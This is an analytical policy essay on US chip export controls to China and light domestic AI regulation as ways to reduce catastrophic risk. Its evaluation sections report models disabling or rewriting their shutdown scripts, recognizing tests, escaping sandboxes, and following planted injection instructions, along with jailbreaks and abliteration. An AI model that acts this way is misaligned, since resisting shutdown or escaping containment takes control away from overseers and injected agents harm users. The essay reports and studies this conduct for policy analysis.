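# Whether denying rivals compute while regulating domestic labs lightly can reduce catastrophic AI risk

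## What the policy consists of and what it would have to achieve

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, while placing few binding safety duties on the American companies that build the most capable AI models. Some officials, companies and researchers defend this combination as a way to make a catastrophe less likely. They argue that the worst danger comes from reckless developers abroad, or that a head start would give American developers time to be careful later. Critics answer that the most capable developers are American and that the policy does not address the danger they pose.

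Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced AI chips, that developers use to train and run models. Denial means keeping chips, chipmaking tools or rented computing power from a rival country's developers, mainly through export controls. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds models at or near the highest level of capability.

### Why compute can be controlled

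A government that wants to slow AI development in another country has little control over most of the inputs. Research ideas spread through papers and people, and anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that have to be manufactured, shipped and installed. Training a frontier model also takes many thousands of them, running for weeks or months in buildings with a very large power supply, so smuggling in a handful makes no difference.

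Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, the American firm that dominates the market, designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, produces Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor for training and running advanced models. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced kind. The US foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to certain goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so officials in Washington can require a license for a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia even if it never enters the United States.

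### The controls on China

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls. Its first large package, in October 2022, covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Later rules changed the performance thresholds, blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, and added more tools and Chinese firms to the lists. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts".

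One of the false starts was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. It also dropped a planned export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so denial now relies on restricting hardware and access to it.

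In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) dealt with the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Officials had until then presumed that they would refuse a license to sell these chips to China; they now decide case by case. To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

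- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and keep out unauthorized remote users.

These conditions protect American supply and exclude barred users, but they do not cover how the buyer will test or secure the models it trains. The government also taxes the trade. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the day after the bureau released the rule, the president proclaimed a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China.

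The licensed quantities are large. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) disclosed that applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000 of them, about a quarter of the total. The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies.

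Far fewer chips have reached the mainland, in large part because the Chinese government has restricted H200 imports to make its companies less dependent on American technology. When the first deliveries arrived in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each buyer had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. By November around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. The part of China's chip shortage caused by its own import restrictions can't be credited to American policy.

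Chinese developers can use controlled chips without importing them by renting them in data centers abroad. This remote access was a major gap in the controls until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. Under this interim final rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule counts linked data centers together,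 and a center that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips also needs a license. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

The same rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made at foreign factories.

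Even so, the denial is only partial. How much the new rule denies will depend on the licenses officials grant, because its text provides for case-by-case review, although Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as a prohibition on renting large quantities of chips. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers and social media users see. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption will work as intended only if someone checks how they are used. McGuire points out in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that US controls do not stop companies from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, and the new rule leaves that gap open.

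His main example of evasion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. In November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department blocked sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, a newly formed Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers, no record in the business and, at the end of that year, $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its trade blacklist, the Entity List, until November 23, 2026. When senators asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang in December how many chips had gone to the company, he gave no figure.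 Regulators can in principle detect purchases this large if they look for them, but without that figure nobody can say how much compute the controls have kept from Chinese developers.

Congress may soon narrow the gaps. McGuire expects it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Another, the MATCH Act, would ban exports to China of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, an older type of lithography tool.

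### The rules at home

No federal law requires an American frontier lab to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to withhold a model that fails. A few states, including California and New York, have passed their own laws. Six companies also signed a voluntary White House accord on safety in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A supplier now needs a federal license to equip a foreign data center that will rent about 760 H200s to a Chinese company, but an American lab can train a model on hundreds of times as many chips without a license.

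### Which risks are at issue

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm. One source is misuse. A terrorist group or a government might use a model to develop a biological weapon or disable a power grid. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and the developers can no longer stop them. A third is war between great powers, which a contest over AI could help cause.

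National-security policy mostly seeks advantages over a rival, such as better weapons, better intelligence and a stronger industry. Military advantage is relative, so the United States gains whenever China loses. For catastrophic risk, the total from all sources matters, because an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond anyone's control would harm Americans whichever country's laboratory it came from. An American lab that skips safety tests to stay ahead improves the country's position but also adds to that total risk.

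The two sets of aims overlap. In explaining the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites the danger that advanced models will help adversaries build weapons of mass destruction, which is a catastrophic risk by any definition. Its other examples are advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms, and disinformation, but not loss of control. These are mostly ordinary parts of rivalry between states, although a severe enough cyberattack could also be a catastrophe.

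### What would have to be true

For denial abroad and light rules at home to lower catastrophic risk, in the way its defenders hope, four conditions matter:

1. **Denial slows dangerous work abroad.** Chinese developers must reach hazardous capabilities later than they otherwise would, or not at all. Higher costs for them are not enough.
2. **The lead is large enough to spend.** The lead is the time, in months, by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Testing, securing and repairing a model takes time, and a lab can take that time without falling behind only if the lead is longer.
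3. **Someone spends it on safety.** Labs or the government must practice restraint, which means deliberately giving up some speed in order to test, secure or align models.
4. **Denial does not create greater dangers.** Any added risk of war, of hastier development or of lost cooperation on safety must be smaller than the risk that denial removes.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that over some period Chinese developers pose a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, American developers 4 percent and a war over AI 1 percent, for a total of about 7 percent. If denying China compute halves the Chinese share, the total falls to 6 percent. If American labs also use their lead to halve their own share, it falls to 4 percent. But if they instead test less because they feel they are in a race, and their share rises to 5 percent, the total returns to 7 percent and the policy has not reduced the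 risk.

The conclusion depends on the starting figures. Someone who puts the Chinese share at 6 percent and the American share at 1 will find denial worthwhile even if no American lab slows down. The argument from reckless foreign developers therefore does not require restraint at home, provided that denial works and does not backfire. The argument from a lead does require it, and with no federal duty in place, labs would have to choose restraint themselves or the government would have to legislate it later.

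People disagree about all four conditions, including the most basic one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, describes a camp around Huang that believes tighter controls would only speed up China's development of its own chips. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure lasting American leadership. That would be a serious defect in a policy for staying ahead, but it matters less for a policy to reduce risk, which might need only a year or two of delay at the right moment, if someone used the time. On new dangers, The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed that American companies, using chips made there, were close to AI of decisive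 strategic value.

### Two readings, and the question of motive

On the risk-reduction reading, denial with light domestic rules is a workable way to lower catastrophic risk, whereas on the advantage reading, the policy serves national or commercial advantage and leaves catastrophic risk largely unaddressed. This can easily be treated as a dispute about what officials want, and there is plenty of evidence about their motives. The January rule refers to maintaining America's "technological superiority" and followed months of lobbying by Huang. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The November rule had different authors. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security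 Council wrote it and directed its release. The document justifies the rule by citing threats to national security.

The Cairo Review essay traces the idea of controlling compute to AI safety researchers who wanted to prevent anyone, not just China, from misusing advanced AI. It dates the turn toward China to around 2021 and 2022. Some of the policy's current supporters still defend it as a way to reduce risk. Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic and its allies the view that the United States can accept limits on the pace of its own AI development only if controls also slow China down.

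The motives are mixed, and sorting them out would not settle what the policy does. An official who cares only about American market share may still block the chips that would have trained a dangerous model, and a sincere safety advocate may support a control that makes war more likely. Knowing officials' motives is useful mainly for predicting whether they will keep the controls and whether anyone will use the lead to slow down. Officials who want sales will be tempted to relax the controls when the terms are good, and those who want supremacy have little reason to let American labs slow down. Motives are very little help in judging whether fewer chips in China means less danger, which has to be judged from the policy's effects.

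## The case that reckless foreign developers are the main danger

If Chinese developers account for most of the danger, denying them chips can lower the total risk even when no American lab slows down. The argument that they do has five steps:

1. Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones. Their models refuse fewer dangerous requests, and the companies publish less about how they test.
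2. They often release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall such a model, and users can remove its safeguards.
3. American law does not reach them. Congress cannot order a company in China to test a model or hold it back.
4. Chips are the one important input that Washington can withhold.
5. American labs are always within reach of American law. If they become dangerous, Congress can regulate them then, so light rules today give up little.

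The first four steps support denial. Light rules at home depend on the fifth, and a person can accept the others without it.

### Who makes the argument

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap in AI. His main concern was American leadership. Anthropic makes the safety case more fully in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China. The company concedes that more Chinese researchers now worry about AI risks, but argues that the trend "has not translated into safety practices on par with labs in the US".

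After a federal test of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". He was mainly warning people who might use Chinese products, which is a much narrower claim than that Chinese labs might cause a catastrophe.

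Elliot Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump that "whoever wins AI, wins" and calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He is criticizing an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants independent evaluators inside labs and checkpoints before each new model ships. So Anthropic accepts the first four steps but not the fifth. Leavy also wants American companies to publish more open-weight models, so he presumably does not regard publication as the main hazard.

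None of these advocates sets out all five steps. The complete argument is a reconstruction of what someone would have to believe to consistently support both denying rivals compute and regulating domestic labs lightly. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) more bluntly calls this reasoning America's favorite "but-China" argument, the claim that the country can't slow down because its rival won't.

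### Evidence on Chinese precautions

The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Evaluators measured resistance to misuse by sending overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. NIST reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the US reference models.

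R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also tested it as an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, and planted malicious instructions where it would encounter them. On average, the R1-0528 agents were 12 times as likely as the American agents to follow those instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials.

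The gap is too wide to dismiss, but the evidence has limits. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the president's AI plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. The 94 percent figure comes from testing one model against one kind of attack more than a year ago.

Anthropic also reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, failed to refuse requests related to weapons of these kinds far more often than US frontier models did. Anthropic competes with these companies, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

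China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. For 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, the firm found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model. Only nine models had such a result by launch. The total includes releases from 2021, when few developers anywhere published such results, and the review covers no American companies, so it cannot show how much the two countries differ in publishing safety results.

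Other sources suggest that the difference is real but smaller than the 3.6 percent figure implies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents and found that only one of the five from companies incorporated in China had a safety framework. Half of all 30 agents had one, so American and European developers often lacked one too. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that Chinese labs acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it.

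All of these counts measure what companies disclose, and a lab could test thoroughly and publish nothing. But outsiders can't credit a company for tests they can't check, and a government deciding whom to trust with chips has some reason to treat silence as a bad sign.

The newer test results are more mixed. In July 2026 CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when evaluators used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Public hijacking attacks never worked on it. But it never refused when evaluators asked it to write working attacks on software over many steps without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than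 American ones. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some may have been useless to an attacker.

The design also favored the American models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models through their makers' services with system-level safeguards (filters that catch dangerous requests and answers) switched on. This is a fair comparison of what attackers can get, since they can download GLM-5.2 without any filters, but it shows little about how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

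### Willingness, ability and control

A refusal rate measures how willing a model is to help with misuse, but the harm that follows also depends on how useful that help is. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. One test used 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the most capable models managed it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

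In a second test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. The evaluators had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them. The comparison is therefore between a fairly weak Chinese model that complies with harmful requests and stronger American models with safeguards. Which is more dangerous depends on how easily an attacker can bypass those safeguards or steal an American model.

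Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result overstates the threat to a well-run network.

Chinese models' weakness is also temporary. CAISI judged the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. Anyone with suitable hardware could therefore have this level of ability without Anthropic's safeguards about four months after Anthropic first offered it with them. This timing makes a better case for worrying about Chinese labs than the refusal rates do. The argument holds even if Chinese models are not the most capable in the world, as long as dangerous abilities soon reach people whom no company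 is watching.

Refusal rates give almost no information about loss of control. A model can decline to discuss nerve agents and still resist being shut down, as Chinese models sometimes do. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, found a recent DeepSeek model safer than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down, though it rarely did so when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The group warned that the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

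Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent of tests with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download a model run it without those guardrails, so publishing weights can raise the risk of loss of control as well as misuse.

In August 2026, at the British institute, Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. American models have also evaded such controls, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) points out. Chinese models share the problem, but these results give no reason to think it is worse in China. The first step of the argument has very little direct support when it comes to loss of control.

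### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights also makes its refusal figures less informative, because users can remove the refusals with methods such as abliteration, which suppresses the part of the model's internal processing that produces them. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Refusals still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but a skilled attacker would find an open-weight model nearly as useful even if it refused every request. For serious attackers, then, the first two steps of the argument describe largely the same danger.

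It is harder to add dangerous knowledge that a model lacks than to remove its refusals. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber capabilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro. A precaution of that kind can still work after the model is published, at least until someone retrains it.

The argument from irreversibility is sound. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Open models are also distributed widely. Leavy puts downloads of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, at three billion in six months.

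Export controls can reduce the risk from dangerous open-weight models only by delaying their release. Once a model is on the internet, the controls can't stop people from downloading it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The delay is useful if people spend it fixing the weaknesses that such models could be used to exploit.

American companies also release open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was in CAISI's 2025 comparison. No federal law stops them from releasing a more dangerous one. A government worried mainly about irreversible release could start with the companies it already has power over. Meanwhile, some Chinese labs are becoming less open. Anthropic observes that they seem to be keeping their best models proprietary, and Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, though DeepSeek still intends to publish weights.

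Open models also have defensive uses. According to The Straits Times, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform used GLM-5.2 to analyze the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that Huawei and Zhejiang University built a modified version of DeepSeek's R1, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. An accurate estimate of the risk from open models has to subtract these benefits, though they do not eliminate the danger.

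Another difficulty with this case is that some of the danger from foreign developers comes from American models. Anthropic attributes much of the Chinese labs' progress to distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking compared with its general ability. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so the copied material would contain few answers to them.

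If that explanation is right, safeguards at an American lab also limit what foreign models can learn through distillation. A rule that made American labs protect their models better would then reduce the risk from China too, whereas foreign risk and domestic rules are separate matters in the five-step argument.

### Chinese rules and recent safety work

The Chinese government can order DeepSeek to test a model, which Congress cannot do. It already imposes binding rules of a kind that American labs do not face at the federal level. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The measures mostly concern content, including political content, and do little about biological weapons or systems escaping control. *Frontier Safety Policies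 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* examines how officials could extend these requirements to make dangerous-capability tests mandatory.

Chinese regulators have written about loss of control for longer than the argument implies. In a 2024 safety framework, issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, they wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. A 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". Thorbecke reports that the third version, from September 2026, also explicitly covers loss of control, unlike the US government's case for its November chip rule.

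These frameworks set out principles, which do not stop a developer from releasing a model. Regulators became more specific in May 2026, when they issued joint guidelines telling developers of AI agents to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. Officials have announced plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI.

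Thorbecke argues that the effort should be taken seriously because the Communist Party is preoccupied with control and gains nothing from machines that threaten its own. Her reasoning is stronger for loss of control over AI than for misuse, since a government that fears rogue AI at home may still welcome a model that can break into foreign networks.

The companies have recently done more to assess their models' risks. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for its Hy4 model. The card included the first outside evaluations of frontier risks published by a major Chinese company. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

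On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy that deals directly with open weights. The Yicai journalist Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes its four areas of concern as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish without the guardrails that surround its online service, since people who download the model won't have them. In each area it will then place the model in one of three tiers:

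- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it once it passes the applicable safety tests.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models available through controlled services. Publication requires further risk analysis, strict mitigation and approval from an internal ethics committee.
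- **L3:** The model matches or beats those frontier models. DeepSeek may publish it only if tests show an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

The policy addresses the right problem because it judges a model in the form an attacker would have. But its lowest tier, L1, has a weakness. The L1 ceiling rises whenever any developer publishes a more dangerous model, so DeepSeek can then release more capable models without the committee's approval. If several labs adopted the same rule, each release would loosen the limit for the others. The safety tests still apply at L1, so much depends on how strict they are.

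DeepSeek also polices itself. Its committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and brings in outside experts when it sees a need. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to the voluntary policies of American labs.

Most of the evidence that Chinese labs are careless predates these steps. They probably still take fewer precautions against misuse, since a system card and a new policy do not make up for years of thin disclosure, but the gap is narrower than the 94 percent figure suggests. If recklessness is the reason for denying chips, evidence of greater care should affect the policy. It currently has no formal way to do so, because the H200 license terms do not depend on how a buyer tests its models.

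### Whether Congress can regulate American labs later

The fifth step rests on a real difference in jurisdiction. Congress can make an American lab test, delay or withdraw a model, and courts can enforce the order. But a law helps only if it takes effect before the danger arrives. Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake economies and shift the balance of power between states. If Congress took a year to pass a safety law, and an agency took another year to write the rules and hire model testers, a process that began now would produce a working law in December 2028.

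In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own, only to selected partners. Anthropic uses the model to argue for denying rivals compute, because if a Chinese lab had built it first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it. The example also counts against waiting to regulate at home. If a less careful American company had built the model first, the federal government would have had no safety statute to stop its release.

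Late regulation can't undo certain harms either. Congress could still regulate an American company that had published a dangerous model, but it would have no power over the copies, a stolen model, or a system that had escaped its developers' control. In the second step of the argument, this irreversibility makes it gravely dangerous for a Chinese lab to publish weights, but the fifth step doesn't account for the same danger if an American lab publishes them.

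Regulation may not become politically easier with time. Anthropic warns that governments in a close race could hesitate to pass safety policies for fear of falling behind. Someone who opposes domestic rules today because China is close behind will have the same objection next year if China is still close. Later regulation therefore depends on compute denial working well enough to remove that objection, and on legislators then deciding that the country can safely slow down.

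A more modest version of the fifth step avoids many of these problems. Congress could choose not to limit the speed of development for now but give an agency the power to inspect frontier models, require reports of serious incidents and block a release in an emergency. Labs would still face fairly light rules, and the government would find out about a dangerous ability in time to act. CAISI already has methods for testing models, and NIST describes it as the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and research. But no law requires American labs to give it a model before release.

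## The case that a lead over China buys time for safety

Another argument for denying China compute is that it gives American labs time to make their own models safe. Those labs could also cause a catastrophe, and they are unlikely to take the time they need while Chinese labs are close behind. Export controls slow the Chinese labs, which lets the American ones be more careful. This argument works even if Chinese developers are no more reckless than American ones, as long as someone uses the lead for safety.

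Dario Amodei of Anthropic is the best-known advocate of this argument. He has consistently supported export controls, but now wants much stricter rules for American labs than he did at first.

### The argument in 2025

Amodei explained his reasoning in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology. If America and China were level, he said, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing ahead, and neither would stop to check for danger. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that if America slowed down, "China will just jump ahead and beat us", calling their argument "absolutely correct".

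He proposed building a lead first. With a two-year lead, he suggested, American developers could spend six months making sure their systems were safe and still be ahead. A country can gain a lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival. Speeding up leaves less time to be careful, so he preferred slowing the rival through export controls, though he expected to need some of both.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose American labs will reach a dangerous capability in 36 months and Chinese labs in 42. Controls that delay the Chinese labs by 18 months increase the lead from 6 months to 24 without changing the American date. The American labs can then spend an extra 6 months on testing, finish in month 42 and still be 18 months ahead. Without controls, they could get the same 24-month lead by working twice as fast and reaching the capability in month 18, but they would have half as long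 to solve the safety problems.

Amodei thought export controls would probably stop working within 10 to 15 years, as Chinese chipmakers caught up, but he expected the critical period to come sooner, in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. He did not expect controls to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, and DeepSeek probably had about 50,000. But he thought they could stop a company from getting a million, because purchases on that scale are hard to hide.

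He doubted that an agreement with Beijing could achieve the same result. He said a treaty might make things 10 percent safer and that governments should take that gain, but that only compelling evidence of a threat to every country would persuade two rival powers to hold back. One law could bind all American companies, however, so even in 2025 his argument left an important place for domestic regulation. He conceded that the whole approach "may be futile".

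### The lead as a budget

A country that delays development by 6 months to work on safety reduces a 24-month lead to 18 months, or a 12-month lead to 6. If it is only 6 months ahead, the delay uses up the whole lead, and any further delay puts it behind. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", which is closer to the 6-month case than to the 24 months in Amodei's example.

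This subtraction is correct only if Chinese labs keep the same pace while American labs pause. They will slow down to the extent that they rely on distillation. If an American lab finishes a model and keeps it private for six months, Chinese labs can't copy its outputs during that time, so the lead shrinks by less than six months. A pause in training doesn't slow them in this way, because they can keep learning from models that are already available.

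Distillation can also shrink a lead that chip controls have created. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic warned in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were using distillation to close the gap rapidly. Labs can respond themselves by restricting access to their models. Chhabra (2025) told senators that Anthropic had barred users in China and other restricted regions, as well as companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered there.

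It is also unclear what the lead consists of. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capabilities the country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a small advantage in frontier models would produce military domination, since manufacturing, energy and engineering talent matter too.

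To buy time for safety, American labs need a lead only in the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and only for as long as the safety work takes. A country that wants to dominate its rival needs a broader and longer-lasting lead, and has less reason to give any of it up.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out when a leader can take precautions and still win. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

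A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, the first team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose this safety level in equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its own choice:

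s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

Here Δ is the leader's margin in capability over the runner-up. At the highest level of enmity, the runner-up would abandon all precautions to win, so the leader can take precautions only up to its margin without losing. If Δ is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, and its expected payoff would be less than 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to cut safety.

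In this model, denying the runner-up compute lowers its capability and widens the leader's margin. With enmity at 1, raising the margin from 0.3 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 70 to 50 percent. But the benefit could disappear if denial also made the two sides more hostile. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 as the margin widened from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 50 percent. The model doesn't estimate how much hostility chip controls cause, but it implies that they can't be judged by the size of the lead alone.

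Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can increase the danger. Better information about capabilities can increase it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risks.

The model depends on strong assumptions:

- **The first team to finish wins everything.** Anthropic rejects this picture of US-China competition. It describes a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line.
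- **Only the winner's precautions matter.** In reality, a lab in second place can also cause a catastrophe, for example by publishing a dangerous open-weight model.
- **Safety and speed trade off one for one.** Some safety work also makes a model more useful, and some precautions cost very little time.
- **Winning early brings no extra reward.** The leader therefore spends its whole margin on safety. A real lab earns money by releasing a model sooner, so it may keep the margin or use it to get further ahead.
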